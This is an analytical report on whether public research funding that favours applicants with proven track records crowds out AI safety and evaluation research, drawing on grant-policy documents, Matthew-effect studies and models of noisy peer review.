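# Does capability-following public funding crowd out AI safety research?

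## What the question asks

Many public funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research favor applicants who have already shown what they can do. Suppose one such funder can support only one more project. One team has built a model that holds the record on a well-known test and wants to build a stronger one. Another team wants to test whether people can trust such models, including whether their safeguards withstand a determined attacker. The first team can submit a working system, publications and proof of enough computing power, while the second has a good question and perhaps a pilot study. A fair-minded reviewer who considers safety important could still choose the first team, just because it looks more likely to finish what it promises.

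Capability-following funding is public funding that goes to people, institutions or projects with demonstrated capacity, such as past grants, publications, working systems or computing power. "Capability" here means the applicant's, not the AI system's, so testers with a long record would benefit too. Crowding out happens when spending on one activity causes people to do less of another than they otherwise would. The question is whether backing proven applicants leaves governments with less AI safety research than they would otherwise have, and less than they should have.

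Economists often use "crowding out" in a different sense, to mean public money replacing private money. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* that public research and development (R&D) brings in private R&D instead of replacing it. That may well be right, but safety and capabilities research could still compete within the public budget.

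### From appropriation to grant

By the time reviewers compare applicants who build AI systems with those who test them, other people have decided how much money is available and roughly what it is for.

The United States has no central research fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Each agency drafts its own research budget, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revises and approves it, and the president sends the result to Congress. Congress then makes an appropriation, which gives an agency or program a sum of money before anyone chooses individual proposals. The appropriation can differ a lot from the president's request. For fiscal year 2026, the president asked for a 55% cut in research funding at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly pays for university research groups, and Congress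 cut it by 3%. An authorization only permits a later appropriation. Congress had authorized $17.8 billion for NSF for that year, but appropriations have mostly fallen short of authorized levels since 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

Demonstrated capacity can count here only loosely, when legislators prefer agencies that look successful. Some safety work gets all its basic funding at this step. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's regular money comes from an annual appropriations act through three accounts, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Such a budget can grow or shrink without proposals competing against each other.

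Priorities and programs come next. In its guidance for fiscal year 2027, the White House (2025) told agencies to emphasize, among other AI topics, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), controllability, and robustness against attack. Kratsios and Vought (2026), the heads of the White House science office and OMB, issued the guidance for fiscal year 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*. Its AI priorities include using AI for scientific discovery, large models trained for particular sciences, datasets to train them on, and automated laboratories, but not interpretability or control. This change, whatever its cause, happened before any grant reviewer had two track records to compare.

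Track records can matter at this step through a program's terms. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to favor projects that bring in outside money, partly because such money shows "market validation". A team with industrial backers will find it easier to attract that money than a team whose work might embarrass such backers. But in the same memo, they also ask agencies to fund work that industry is unlikely to pursue, and to draw up "gap maps" of neglected problems so that they rely less on past funding patterns.

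Applicants submit their proposals only at this stage. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a program officer checks that the proposal is complete, outside experts usually review it, and the agency weighs their advice along with other factors. Reviewers apply two criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). For both, the NSF rulebook requires them to consider how well qualified the person, team or organization is. They also consider whether the applicants have adequate resources, according to the University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & Funding Priorities*. Early results help too. The White House's *Science* (2026), a report calling for reform of research funding, describes a young scientist who spends two to four months on a proposal, partly gathering preliminary data for the project she needs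 money for.

Program officers have some freedom to correct for this. When choosing a set of awards, they may consider "capacity building in a new and promising research area", which favors people without much of a record. Their discretion has grown since December 2025, when NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) lowered the usual minimum from three reviews to two and let officers recommend an award without a panel discussion. A week later, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the cap on grants for early, exploratory ideas from $300,000 to $400,000. Before making an award, though, NSF may still check that the organization has the financial resources to run the project.

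Political appointees also have a say in awards. An executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), requires them to use their own judgment and treat peer review as advice. It directs grants to a broad range of recipients and away from "a select group of repeat players". It also calls for a mix of recipients, some likely to produce "immediately demonstrable results" and some with longer-term potential. Both the builders and the testers could do well under the order.

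### Capability research and safety research

Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful or more useful, including in science and industry. Training a model to predict the properties of new materials is one example. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) lists prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and scalability among the goals that count as general capabilities.

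Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and controllable. For example, a team might train an image classifier to detect pictures unlike those it was trained on and refer them to a person. In this report, the term also covers evaluation and oversight research unless a narrower sense is stated. Evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) mentions tests for deception and for abilities relevant to cyberattacks or to chemical and biological weapons. Oversight research studies how people and institutions can monitor, check and correct AI systems, including how to detect when many AI agents coordinate without their users' knowledge.

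Researchers in the field make similar distinctions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts system evaluations under risk assessment and covers building trustworthy systems in a separate chapter.

Some projects count as both safety and capability research. For example, training a model to follow clear instructions more faithfully looks like safety research because it makes the model easier to control. But it also makes the model a better product, and the 2023 checklist names "executing clear instructions" as a general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found the same overlap in benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability closely enough that a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher score as safety progress.

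*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to judging research by its effect on extreme risks, suggests asking whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capability. Its example is anomaly detection, the skill of the image classifier above. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at it, but researchers can also improve it without raising accuracy. The test is sensible for a finished experiment, but a funder has to apply it to a proposal, before there are any results, and may guess wrong.

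### Four links

The claim that capability-following funding crowds out AI safety research is a chain of four claims:

1. Funders reward demonstrated capacity.
2. Safety work has less of it to show.
3. Money or people that go to capability research are thereby lost to safety research.
4. The safety research that remains is too little.

Written criteria are weak evidence on whether funders reward capacity, since reviewers can ignore them. Finding that famous scientists win more grants isn't enough either, because they may write better proposals. McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*, reported the White House's complaint that American research centers too heavily on elite institutions. The complaint is consistent with funders rewarding capacity, but it doesn't separate reputation from merit. Better evidence would compare applicants with equally good proposals and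 different records, as some research on the Matthew effect (the tendency of early success to bring more later success than merit alone would) tries to do. If records made no difference in such comparisons, the first step of the argument would fail.

One could test the claim that safety applicants have less to show by comparing how reviewers scored safety and capability teams on qualifications, resources and early results, for ideas of similar quality. Equal scores would refute the claim. In a National Science Board (2025) survey of NSF staff, 96% thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so for broader impacts, and 61% gave merit more weight. This hints that work whose main payoff is a benefit to society might be at a disadvantage, though the survey wasn't about AI proposals and plenty of safety research has intellectual merit. If *Safetywashing* is right,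 some safety projects can also show fast-rising benchmark scores, because their benchmarks follow general capability. Any penalty would then fall mainly on the safety work that differs most from capability research.

Displacement is the hardest part to test because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Good evidence would be a program with a fixed budget that funded capability proposals because of their teams' records, while fundable safety proposals fell just below the cutoff. Good evidence that researchers were also displaced would be people who wanted to work on safety but moved to capability research because the grants were there. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, argues that fierce competition draws labor into capability work and away from safety. That argument is based on the incentives of people in a race,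 and public grant programs may work differently. Separate budgets for the two kinds of research, or a lack of good safety proposals waiting for funding, would count against displacement. So would evidence that capability grants help safety research by training people and paying for computers that safety researchers later use.

Saying that too little money remains for safety research requires a standard for how much is enough. Kraprayoon argues that companies fix the failures that hurt their business and neglect costly basic work on how models behave, and says agencies could move 5 to 10% of existing AI research funds to security and assurance. That range suggests what agencies could do without new money and is not an estimate of the best level. CSIS also thinks companies underinvest in subjects such as interpretability, but it makes the same argument for early-stage AI research in general.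 The argument therefore supports public funding but doesn't settle how to divide it. Deciding that requires comparing what the next dollar buys in safety research with what it buys elsewhere. The claim that safety research gets too little would fail if the field lacked absorptive capacity, meaning the people, computing power and institutions to spend more money well, or if private funders already covered the most valuable work.

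### Small, displaced or suboptimal

Calling a safety budget small means comparing it with something else, usually all public spending on AI research. The budget is displaced if funders would have spent more on safety if they had chosen what to fund in a different way. It is suboptimal, as used here, if moving another dollar into safety research would do more good than leaving it where it is.

The table gives four invented countries, each of which spends $1,000 million a year on AI research.

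| Country's safety budget | Safety spending now ($ million) | If funders ignored track records ($ million) | Best level ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Displaced only | 300 | 350 | 300 |
| Suboptimal only | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Small, displaced and suboptimal | 20 | 60 | 100 |

The country whose budget is merely small might have very few safety researchers, so more money would do little good for now. It spends $20 million, the same as the country in the last row, so we can't distinguish the two by budget alone.

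In the column for funders who ignore track records, total AI spending stays the same and only the way they choose what to fund changes. Cutting capability research would be a different experiment, because the government might spend the savings outside AI, such as on roads.

The remedies also differ. If funders stopped considering track records, safety spending in the "displaced only" country would rise to $50 million above its best level. The same reform would change nothing in the "suboptimal only" country, where closing the $100 million shortfall would require a larger appropriation or deliberately moving money from other AI research.

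## How past success attracts further research grants

Some grant programs require reviewers to reward demonstrated capacity, so part of the first claim is easy to settle. It is harder to tell whether past winners get more funding than their ability alone would bring them. Researchers have studied this mainly by following scientists who narrowly won or missed an early grant.

### Rules that favor proven applicants

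Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) awards Investigator Grants, which cover a scientist's salary and research costs, mostly on track record. Its *Investigator Grants 2027 Guidelines* (2026) give track record 70% of the score and the quality and significance of the proposed research 30%. Half of the track-record portion is for publications, and the rest is for leadership and the impact of earlier research. If reviewers use the same scale for everything, an applicant who leads by one point on track record beats a rival who leads by two points on the proposal. NHMRC does judge achievements "relative to opportunity", so a scientist who took a year off for illness shouldn't lose points for it. It is less clear whether this would help someone whose field barely existed ten years ago.

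The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC) also rates the applicants themselves. Its *Discovery Grants Merit Indicators* include a separate rating for "Excellence of the Researcher", and the highest mark goes to people whom others acknowledge as leaders, which comes close to rewarding reputation directly.

Under formula funding, a government divides money among universities according to their past results, such as publications or grants won, without judging any new proposal. Suppose it adds 20 cents to every dollar of competitive grants. A university whose AI lab wins $5 million then gets another $1 million, which it can use to hire people who will write the next proposals. It could also spend that $1 million on a field with no record at all, rather than on the lab that earned it. The formula also affects researchers' grant applications. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues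 (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, warn that when institutions use grants as a performance indicator, researchers have a reason to apply for more money than their work needs.

Matching rules require applicants to raise part of the cost elsewhere. With a one-to-one match, a team gets $1 million of public money only if it has raised $1 million from a company, a charity or its own university. Kratsios and Vought's guidance includes a milder version, a preference for outside money. A safety team with a generous donor could meet such a requirement as easily as a capability team with a corporate sponsor.

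Computing time can also go to teams that already have capacity. The US Department of Energy awards time on its fastest supercomputers through a competition called INCITE, the main way for scientists to get access to them, according to *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), an announcement from OLCF, the computing center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In its slides for applicants, INCITE (2026) asks for projects with large potential impact and for runs so demanding that they "cannot be done anywhere else". The second condition avoids wasting a supercomputer on small jobs, but it also suits teams that already know how to run enormous calculations. A group that wants to train a large scientific model can probably meet it more easily than one that wants to run thousands of small tests on an existing model, because ordinary servers can handle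 those tests.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

The sociologist Robert Merton described the Matthew effect in 1968, naming it after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The effect is hard to measure because a scientist who repeatedly wins grants may simply be better than other applicants.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch program that gives €250,000 grants to scientists who have recently finished a PhD. The Dutch research council ranks applicants by reviewers' scores, then funds everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it. Because the scores are imprecise, applicants just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, and which of them gets the money is largely luck. Comparing these two groups therefore shows the effect of the grant itself, a method economists call a regression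 discontinuity design.

Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners collected an average of about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers over the next eight years, which was more than twice as much. The gap had been €40,000 after four years, so it was still growing. The winners' later grants were no larger than the losers', but they won them more often. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants next to each other had similar chances of winning later grants. If the winners had just been slightly better scientists, there should have been gaps all along the ranking, not only at the cutoff.

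Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations, or the h-index, which combines the two, in the years after the award. A jump would be expected if the grant had improved the winners' research. This counts against the usual explanation, found for example in *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation*, that one award makes scientists more productive and their productivity helps win the next. Two other explanations fit the Dutch data, though the study can't distinguish between them. Reviewers may treat an earlier grant as a mark of quality, or the grant may give its holder time to write a stronger proposal.

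Part of the gap in mid-career grants arises because the narrow losers applied less often. Only 40% of them ever applied for one, compared with 59% of the narrow winners, even though the losers were no more likely to have left academia or the country. Among those who did apply, about 44% of the winners and 25% of the losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, applying less would explain a little under a third of the gap. The true share could differ, because the losers who didn't apply may not have had the same chances as those who did.

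The early grant also raised the chance of becoming a full professor from 19% to 28%, and the next reviewer can count a professorship as another achievement.

A British study found much the same in medicine. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council with 406 applicants who reached the final round and lost. The winners had more research income afterwards but, as a group, no more publications or citations. However, women who won received more citations than women who lost. In interviews, female winners praised the protected research time, maternity policies and mentoring, which may partly explain the difference. An early grant therefore seems to improve some people's work, or at least to get it noticed.

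### A larger replication and a smaller effect

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Dutch analysis on a much larger scale for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work. It covered 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Canada, Luxembourg, Austria and the United Kingdom.

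Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early-career funding later won further funding from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Most of that gap reflects differences that existed before the first decision. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Traag and colleagues estimate a causal effect of about 3 percentage points, with roughly a 9% chance that it is zero or negative. In the earlier Dutch study, the difference was 16 points.

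RoRI's announcement of these results, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, overstates them by reporting evidence of the effect across all funders and countries. Near the cutoff, winners did far better than losers at Luxembourg's research fund (46% against 14%), but they did worse at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (38% against 50%), and for most funders the difference was too uncertain to be much evidence either way. The Canadian agency offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants it rejects, which might be why losing did less harm there.

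Some of the contrast with the Dutch study may come from the method. Most of the 14 programs had no strict cutoff, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate one and take the five nearest applicants on each side. They also couldn't follow applicants from one funder to another, so a rejected applicant who found money elsewhere looks in their data like someone who gave up. This could make the Matthew effect seem larger than it is.

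A statistical model extended the analysis beyond applicants near the funding cutoff by estimating each applicant's quality from citations and review scores. For two applicants of the same average quality, the one with an earlier grant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for the one without. Earlier grants did not clearly raise review scores. The estimated effect was slightly negative, though it turned positive for some funders under some assumptions. So the advantage seems to come mostly from past winners applying more often.

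This makes it less likely that reviewers are just impressed by a list of past awards. It doesn't show that they give track records the right weight, though. The model treats citations as a sign of quality, so a panel that cared far too much about citations could appear to have good judgment. Drawing lots among nearly tied applicants would spread first grants more fairly, but given this finding, those who lose the draw might still not apply again. RoRI suggests telling people how close they came and encouraging the best of them to reapply.

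The replication also tested whether early failure makes scientists stronger. Wang and colleagues had reported in 2019 that narrow losers who tried again went on to outperform narrow winners. Traag and colleagues found no such difference when they included everyone near the cutoff, whether or not they reapplied. The difference appeared only among people who applied twice. Between their first and second applications, narrow losers in this group published papers with 6.35 times the average number of citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 for narrow winners. If losers try again only when their research has gone well, and winners try again regardless, the losers who remain will look better even if rejection taught them nothing. Funders therefore shouldn't count on rejection to improve the good researchers they turn away. One of the peer reviews that *eLife* published with *The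 Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* adds that the setback effect seems to come from a single funder, Austria's.

### Ability, reputation and capacity

Ability and reputation are hard to separate because reviewers judge both from the same evidence. A famous paper shows that its author can do good research, and it also adds to the author's reputation. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises the concern that past grants exaggerate real differences between researchers, so that equally good proposals from less well-known people lose. It also acknowledges that if some researchers really are better, a sensible funder will pick them repeatedly.

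Researchers often use matching to separate an award's effect from the winner's ability. They compare winners with similar scientists who didn't win, or with finalists for the same award, as *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* explains. If the winners do better afterwards, the award probably helped them. But researchers can match people only on what they can measure. Two scientists with equally long publication lists may differ in originality, and the award committee may have chosen the more original one.

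The British study has this weakness. Stavropoulou and Viney weighted their applicants so that winners and losers were alike in age, publications, earlier funding and other recorded traits, but they couldn't weight for traits missing from the data. In a side result, applicants who had already secured funding had about twice the odds of winning, with other traits held equal, while publication and citation counts made no clear difference. This looks like a reward for past grants as such, but earlier winners may also have had some real strength that reviewers could see and the data didn't record.

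Comparing people just above and below a cutoff mostly avoids this, but it applies only to borderline cases. *The long-term causal effects of winning an ERC grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) examines the large grants that the European Research Council (ERC) gives to individual scientists. Near the cutoff, winning made no statistically significant difference to how much researchers published or how good it was. Ghirelli and colleagues also compared how winners and losers in general changed over time. Winners in several fields, including chemistry and medicine, gained in output and in their ability to attract other EU money, and the top-ranked applicants seem to account for most of this. So the best scientists may turn a grant into better work and earn part of their later success. But this comparison assumes that winners and losers would otherwise have developed in parallel, and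 the very best may have been rising faster anyway.

Besides talent and fame, a lab's capacity can help it win grants. A lab that spent its last grant on computers and experienced engineers is better placed to do the next project, even if it won the last grant by luck. This probably matters more for AI labs than for a typical Dutch scientist just out of a PhD, because experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. Reviewers would be right to take the equipment into account, but if they all do, a lucky early grant can shape who gets money for years without anyone making an unreasonable decision.

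### When a few researchers get most of the money

In Québec, 20% to 25% of researchers, depending on the field, received 80% of the grant money from 1998 to 2012. Mongeon and colleagues compared the funding and publications of 12,720 researchers there to see whether giving more money to well-funded researchers produced proportionally more research.

They fitted the equation ln(*Q*) = ln(*α*) + *β* ln(*K*), where *K* is a researcher's yearly funding, *Q* is yearly output and *α* is a constant. If *β* is 1, a researcher with twice the funding produces twice as much. If *β* is below 1, output grows more slowly than funding, which economists call diminishing returns. For articles in the natural sciences and engineering, *β* was 0.321, so twice the funding went with about 1.25 times as many articles (2^0.321).

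Excluding outliers, such as people with huge grants and few papers, changes those results considerably. The percentages below, calculated from the *β* values of Mongeon and colleagues, show the increase in output associated with a doubling of funding. Top-cited articles are those among the 10% most cited in their specialty. If output rose in proportion to funding, every figure would be 100%.

| Field | Articles, all researchers | Articles, without outliers | Top-cited articles, all researchers | Top-cited articles, without outliers |
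|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Health | 19% | 32% | 18% | 56% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 25% | 90% | 18% | 133% |
| Social sciences | 14% | 56% | 6% | 30% |

AI research belongs mostly in the natural sciences and engineering. In that group, when Mongeon and colleagues excluded outliers, the number of articles rose almost in proportion to funding, and the number of top-cited articles rose more than proportionally. Their study is therefore weaker evidence against large AI grants than its title suggests. But when they fitted a more flexible curve to the same data, also without outliers, output rose fastest up to about 50,000 Canadian dollars of funding a year and began to fall at around 300,000.

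The outliers offer little support for big grants. The 20 best-funded researchers in the natural sciences and engineering received about 40 times as much money as the rest and published about 5 times as many papers. Their citations were slightly below average for their specialties. Many were deans or heads of department. They may have lent their names to applications while colleagues did the research, in which case their reputations attracted money that their own output didn't justify. Mongeon and colleagues can't confirm this, and they don't claim that funding caused any of the differences in output.

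Other studies mostly had similar results. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, found that researchers with large grants in three Canadian disciplines had less scientific impact per dollar. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 papers closely. Nineteen of these tested whether larger grants were associated with better results. In 17, results got worse with grant size, stayed flat, or improved less and less above some threshold. The other two found that more money was associated with better results, but didn't test whether the benefit shrank as grants grew.

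The case for concentrating funding is strongest where research needs a critical mass of people or costly equipment. If ten AI teams each get a tenth of a computing cluster, none may be able to run an experiment that one team could run with the whole cluster. Aagaard and colleagues also report arguments that large, stable grants attract good staff and leave them free to take risks, and that fewer grants mean less paperwork. Some supporters also argue that funders spread money more evenly than differences in scientific output justify.

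The main argument against concentrating grants is that nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed, and peer reviewers aren't reliable enough to pick the few best. A funder that makes more grants can try more projects. Leaders of big groups can also end up managing and fundraising instead of doing research. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, but that most countries concentrate funding too much. They suspect that research groups often don't need much money to reach critical mass.

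That may be right for most of science, but it is hard to apply to AI. About half of the 92 papers covered medical research, and more than half concerned the United States or Canada. The threshold also varied widely. In one set of American biomedical grants, output fell once a lab had more than about $750,000, while in another, returns began to diminish only at around $4.5 million. A safety team studying small models may be well below any such threshold, while a team that needs to train large ones could be far above it and still lack enough computing power.

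### From people to topics

A funder could give all its money to a few famous labs and still support plenty of safety research, if those labs wanted to do it. Studies so far have measured which people and institutions get money and how much they publish, but rarely what they work on.

Researchers quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022) measured risk-taking by the novelty of applicants' publications. Applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win ERC grants, especially early in their careers, even if they had written some of the most cited papers in their fields. A funder that avoids risky work may well avoid a new field, but a project's topic doesn't determine its risk, since some safety research is quite conventional and some capability research is highly speculative.

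Several writers cited in the review by Aagaard and colleagues fear that heavy spending on a few specialties deprives other promising areas of money, and that well-funded units keep themselves going and make it harder for funders to respond when priorities change. If so, a government that decided to care more about AI safety would have much of its money tied up in labs built for something else. These are mostly arguments rather than evidence, and Aagaard and colleagues call for more attention to how concentration affects the questions that scientists ask.

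Subject fields can also have something like a track record. *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”* examines whether a field's size predicts which subjects won money in Germany's Excellence Initiative, a national competition among universities. If such competitions favor large fields, a small field like AI safety would be at a disadvantage even if its researchers were outstanding. The study also cites earlier work showing that most of the winning universities held leading or average positions before they won.

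One reviewer of the replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, objected that its model leaves out the emergence of new fields and funders' decisions to move toward them. These may be the most important factors to understand for AI safety.

The effect on safety research depends on whether established researchers or newcomers are more likely to do it. Suppose a funder makes 100 AI grants, 80 to established researchers and 20 to newcomers. If 5% of the established researchers' projects and 20% of the newcomers' projects are about safety, the funder supports 8 safety projects. Moving 20 grants from established researchers to newcomers would raise that to 11. The move would change nothing if both groups worked on safety equally often, and it would reduce the number if established researchers did so more often.

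Established researchers can also move into safety. Someone known for building image classifiers could apply for funding to make them more reliable, and under a system like NHMRC's, where reviewers consider ten years of publications, most of their earlier work would still count. Funding that follows capacity might help safety research by bringing in well-equipped labs that a newcomer would take years to build. How many researchers would move depends partly on how hard it is to change topic, and partly on whether reviewers accept a record in one kind of AI research as proof of ability in another.

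## Why safety and evaluation work can look weak in a funding competition

A well-known lab that turns to AI safety still has to persuade reviewers that its new project is worth the money. That is harder if reviewers can't easily tell a good safety project from a bad one, or if they overlook part of the benefit. Economists and computer scientists have models of both problems, mostly designed for workplaces and college admissions. These models don't always predict that hard-to-judge work will lose.

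### Rewarding what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay a worker when it can measure only some of the worker's tasks. One example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which show up in test scores, and creative thinking, which doesn't. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, the teacher may work harder, but will also move time from creative thinking to test preparation.

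In the simplest version of the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the burden of that effort, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂. Because an extra hour is equally tiring on either task, the worker will split time between them only if *a*₁ = *a*₂. If the employer can't measure creative thinking, *a*₂ is zero, and any bonus for test scores leads the worker to put all their effort into raising them. An employer who needs both tasks done should therefore pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

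That result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, since otherwise they would do nothing for a fixed wage. It also assumes that the tasks compete for effort. If doing one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can increase effort on both.

Researchers know that their next grant depends partly on what they can show from this one, even though funders don't pay bonuses. Suppose a team can spend a year either raising an AI model's score on a well-known test or looking for ways to defeat its safeguards. If the next reviewers will mainly notice record scores, the team has a reason to choose the first, even if its members think the second is just as valuable. Some people will study safeguards anyway because they care about the subject, so the incentive is probably weaker than in the model. And if building a stronger AI model gives the team something worth testing,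 rewards for capability research could lead to more safety research.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer with two workers should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one and the rest to the other. For a funder, the equivalent would be separate programs for the two kinds of research.

### Noisy reviews

The multitask model describes what researchers choose to work on. Reviewers then choose among the proposals, and they make mistakes. Statisticians call these mistakes noise if they are as likely to be too generous as too harsh.

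Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of capability and safety proposals. In both fields, the proposals' true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. Reviewers can judge capability proposals using benchmark scores and earlier systems, so their errors have a standard deviation of only 5. They have less evidence for judging safety proposals, so their errors there have a standard deviation of 20.

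A reviewer who knows this should treat a very high safety score with suspicion, because luck probably explains much of it. The best estimate of a proposal's value pulls its score toward the average:

estimate = 50 + *λ*(score − 50), where *λ* = *σ*ᵥ² / (*σ*ᵥ² + *σ*ₑ²)

Here *σ*ᵥ is the standard deviation of true value, and *σ*ₑ is the standard deviation of the review error. The reliability *λ* is 0.8 for capability proposals and 0.2 for safety proposals. If the funder supports every project with an estimate above 60, a capability proposal needs a score above 62.5, while a safety proposal needs a score above 100. About 13% of capability proposals pass, compared with 1.3% of safety proposals, even though the two fields are equally good.

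But if the funder has plenty of money and lowers the cutoff to 45, 71% of capability proposals and 87% of safety proposals pass. Discounting has pulled the safety estimates close to 50, so few fall below 45.

Safety proposals can also have the advantage at the high cutoff. If reviewers rank proposals by raw score, without discounting for noise, 33% of safety proposals score above 60, compared with 19% of capability proposals, because noisier scores are more spread out. But the safety proposals that pass have an average true value of about 55, compared with 63 for the capability proposals.

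*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) traces the discounting version to a 1977 model of discrimination by Aigner and Cain, in which an employer with noisy information about applicants has a reason to consider their group as well. In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020), a college that discounts in this way and has room for fewer than half of its applicants admits more from the group it can measure precisely. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), such a selector relies more on what it already knows about a candidate when the new information is noisy. Grant reviewers who can't judge a safety proposal on its merits might therefore rely more on the applicant's record.

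*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) shows that when candidates are selected by raw score, the group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places if fewer than half of all candidates pass, and less if more than half pass. The paper also proves that requiring equal pass rates raises the average quality of the winners. In the example, this would raise the average from 57.8 to 58.4 by replacing some lucky safety proposals with better capability proposals. Even with equal pass rates, the noisier group's winners are worth less on average, as *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves.

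So whether noise hurts safety research depends on how many proposals the funder can support and how reviewers treat uncertain scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, report that science agencies typically use a simple average of the scores, which is closer to the raw-score rule. In their experiment, active biomedical researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, and this preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best. Following these preferences would change marginal funding decisions for about 10% of projects. This is some evidence against the discounting version, although individual reviewers may already discount for uncertainty before they write down a score.

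Reviews in AI are noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. Arbuzov (2026) reports in *Decision System Engineering* that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Arbuzov uses 0.34 as an illustrative reliability for a single reviewer, based on an analysis that pooled earlier studies, which falls between the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. These figures don't separate safety from other subjects, so the gap between the two fields in the example remains an assumption.

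### Benefits that reviewers don't see

Bias, unlike noise, pushes errors in the same direction. Some of the value of safety research comes from preventing accidents, but nobody can point to the accidents it prevented. Some comes from negative findings, such as evidence that a popular safeguard doesn't work. If reviewers give no credit for these, they will consistently score safety proposals too low.

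Suppose benefits of this kind account for 10 of the average safety proposal's 50 points, and reviewers miss all 10. The table shows the share of proposals that pass.

| How reviewers use scores | Cutoff | Capability | Safety, all benefits visible | Safety, 10 points hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Discounted for noise | 60 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Discounted for noise | 45 | 71% | 87% | 75% |
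| Raw | 60 | 19% | 33% | 19% |
| Raw | 45 | 67% | 59% | 41% |

Noise helps safety in two of the four rows, but bias hurts it in all four. With raw scores and a cutoff of 60, the bias exactly cancels the advantage from noise.

In the two rows with discounting, reviewers still believe that the average safety proposal is worth 50. They might instead conclude from biased past scores that it is worth 40 and pull each new score toward that, which can make the bias much worse. In that case, only 13% of safety proposals would pass the cutoff of 45, and about four in a million would pass the cutoff of 60.

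The two problems also need different solutions, because averaging more reviewers reduces random error but does little about a bias they share. If a single reviewer's typical error is 20, averaging 16 independent reviewers would reduce it to 5. With discounting and a cutoff of 60, safety proposals would then pass 13% of the time, as capability proposals do. But if all 16 reviewers overlooked the same 10 points, only about 2% of safety proposals would pass. Arbuzov gives a similar example, a panel of 12 people whose training has given them very similar biases. Averaging cuts their noise to 29% of one member's, but reduces their bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent people would. Few funders could afford 16 reviewers anyway, and NSF now requires only two.

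An auditor can look for bias by checking how projects near the cutoff turn out. If barely funded safety projects do better than barely funded capability projects, the funder was probably too hard on safety. Arbuzov warns that such gaps can mislead when groups differ in other ways, as they would here. With raw scores, a safety proposal that just reaches 60 is worth 54 on average, even counting the hidden benefits, while a capability proposal with the same score is worth 58. The auditor would conclude that the funder had been too generous to safety, although reviewers had undervalued every safety proposal by 10 points. The auditor would also need some way to count the accidents that safety work prevented.

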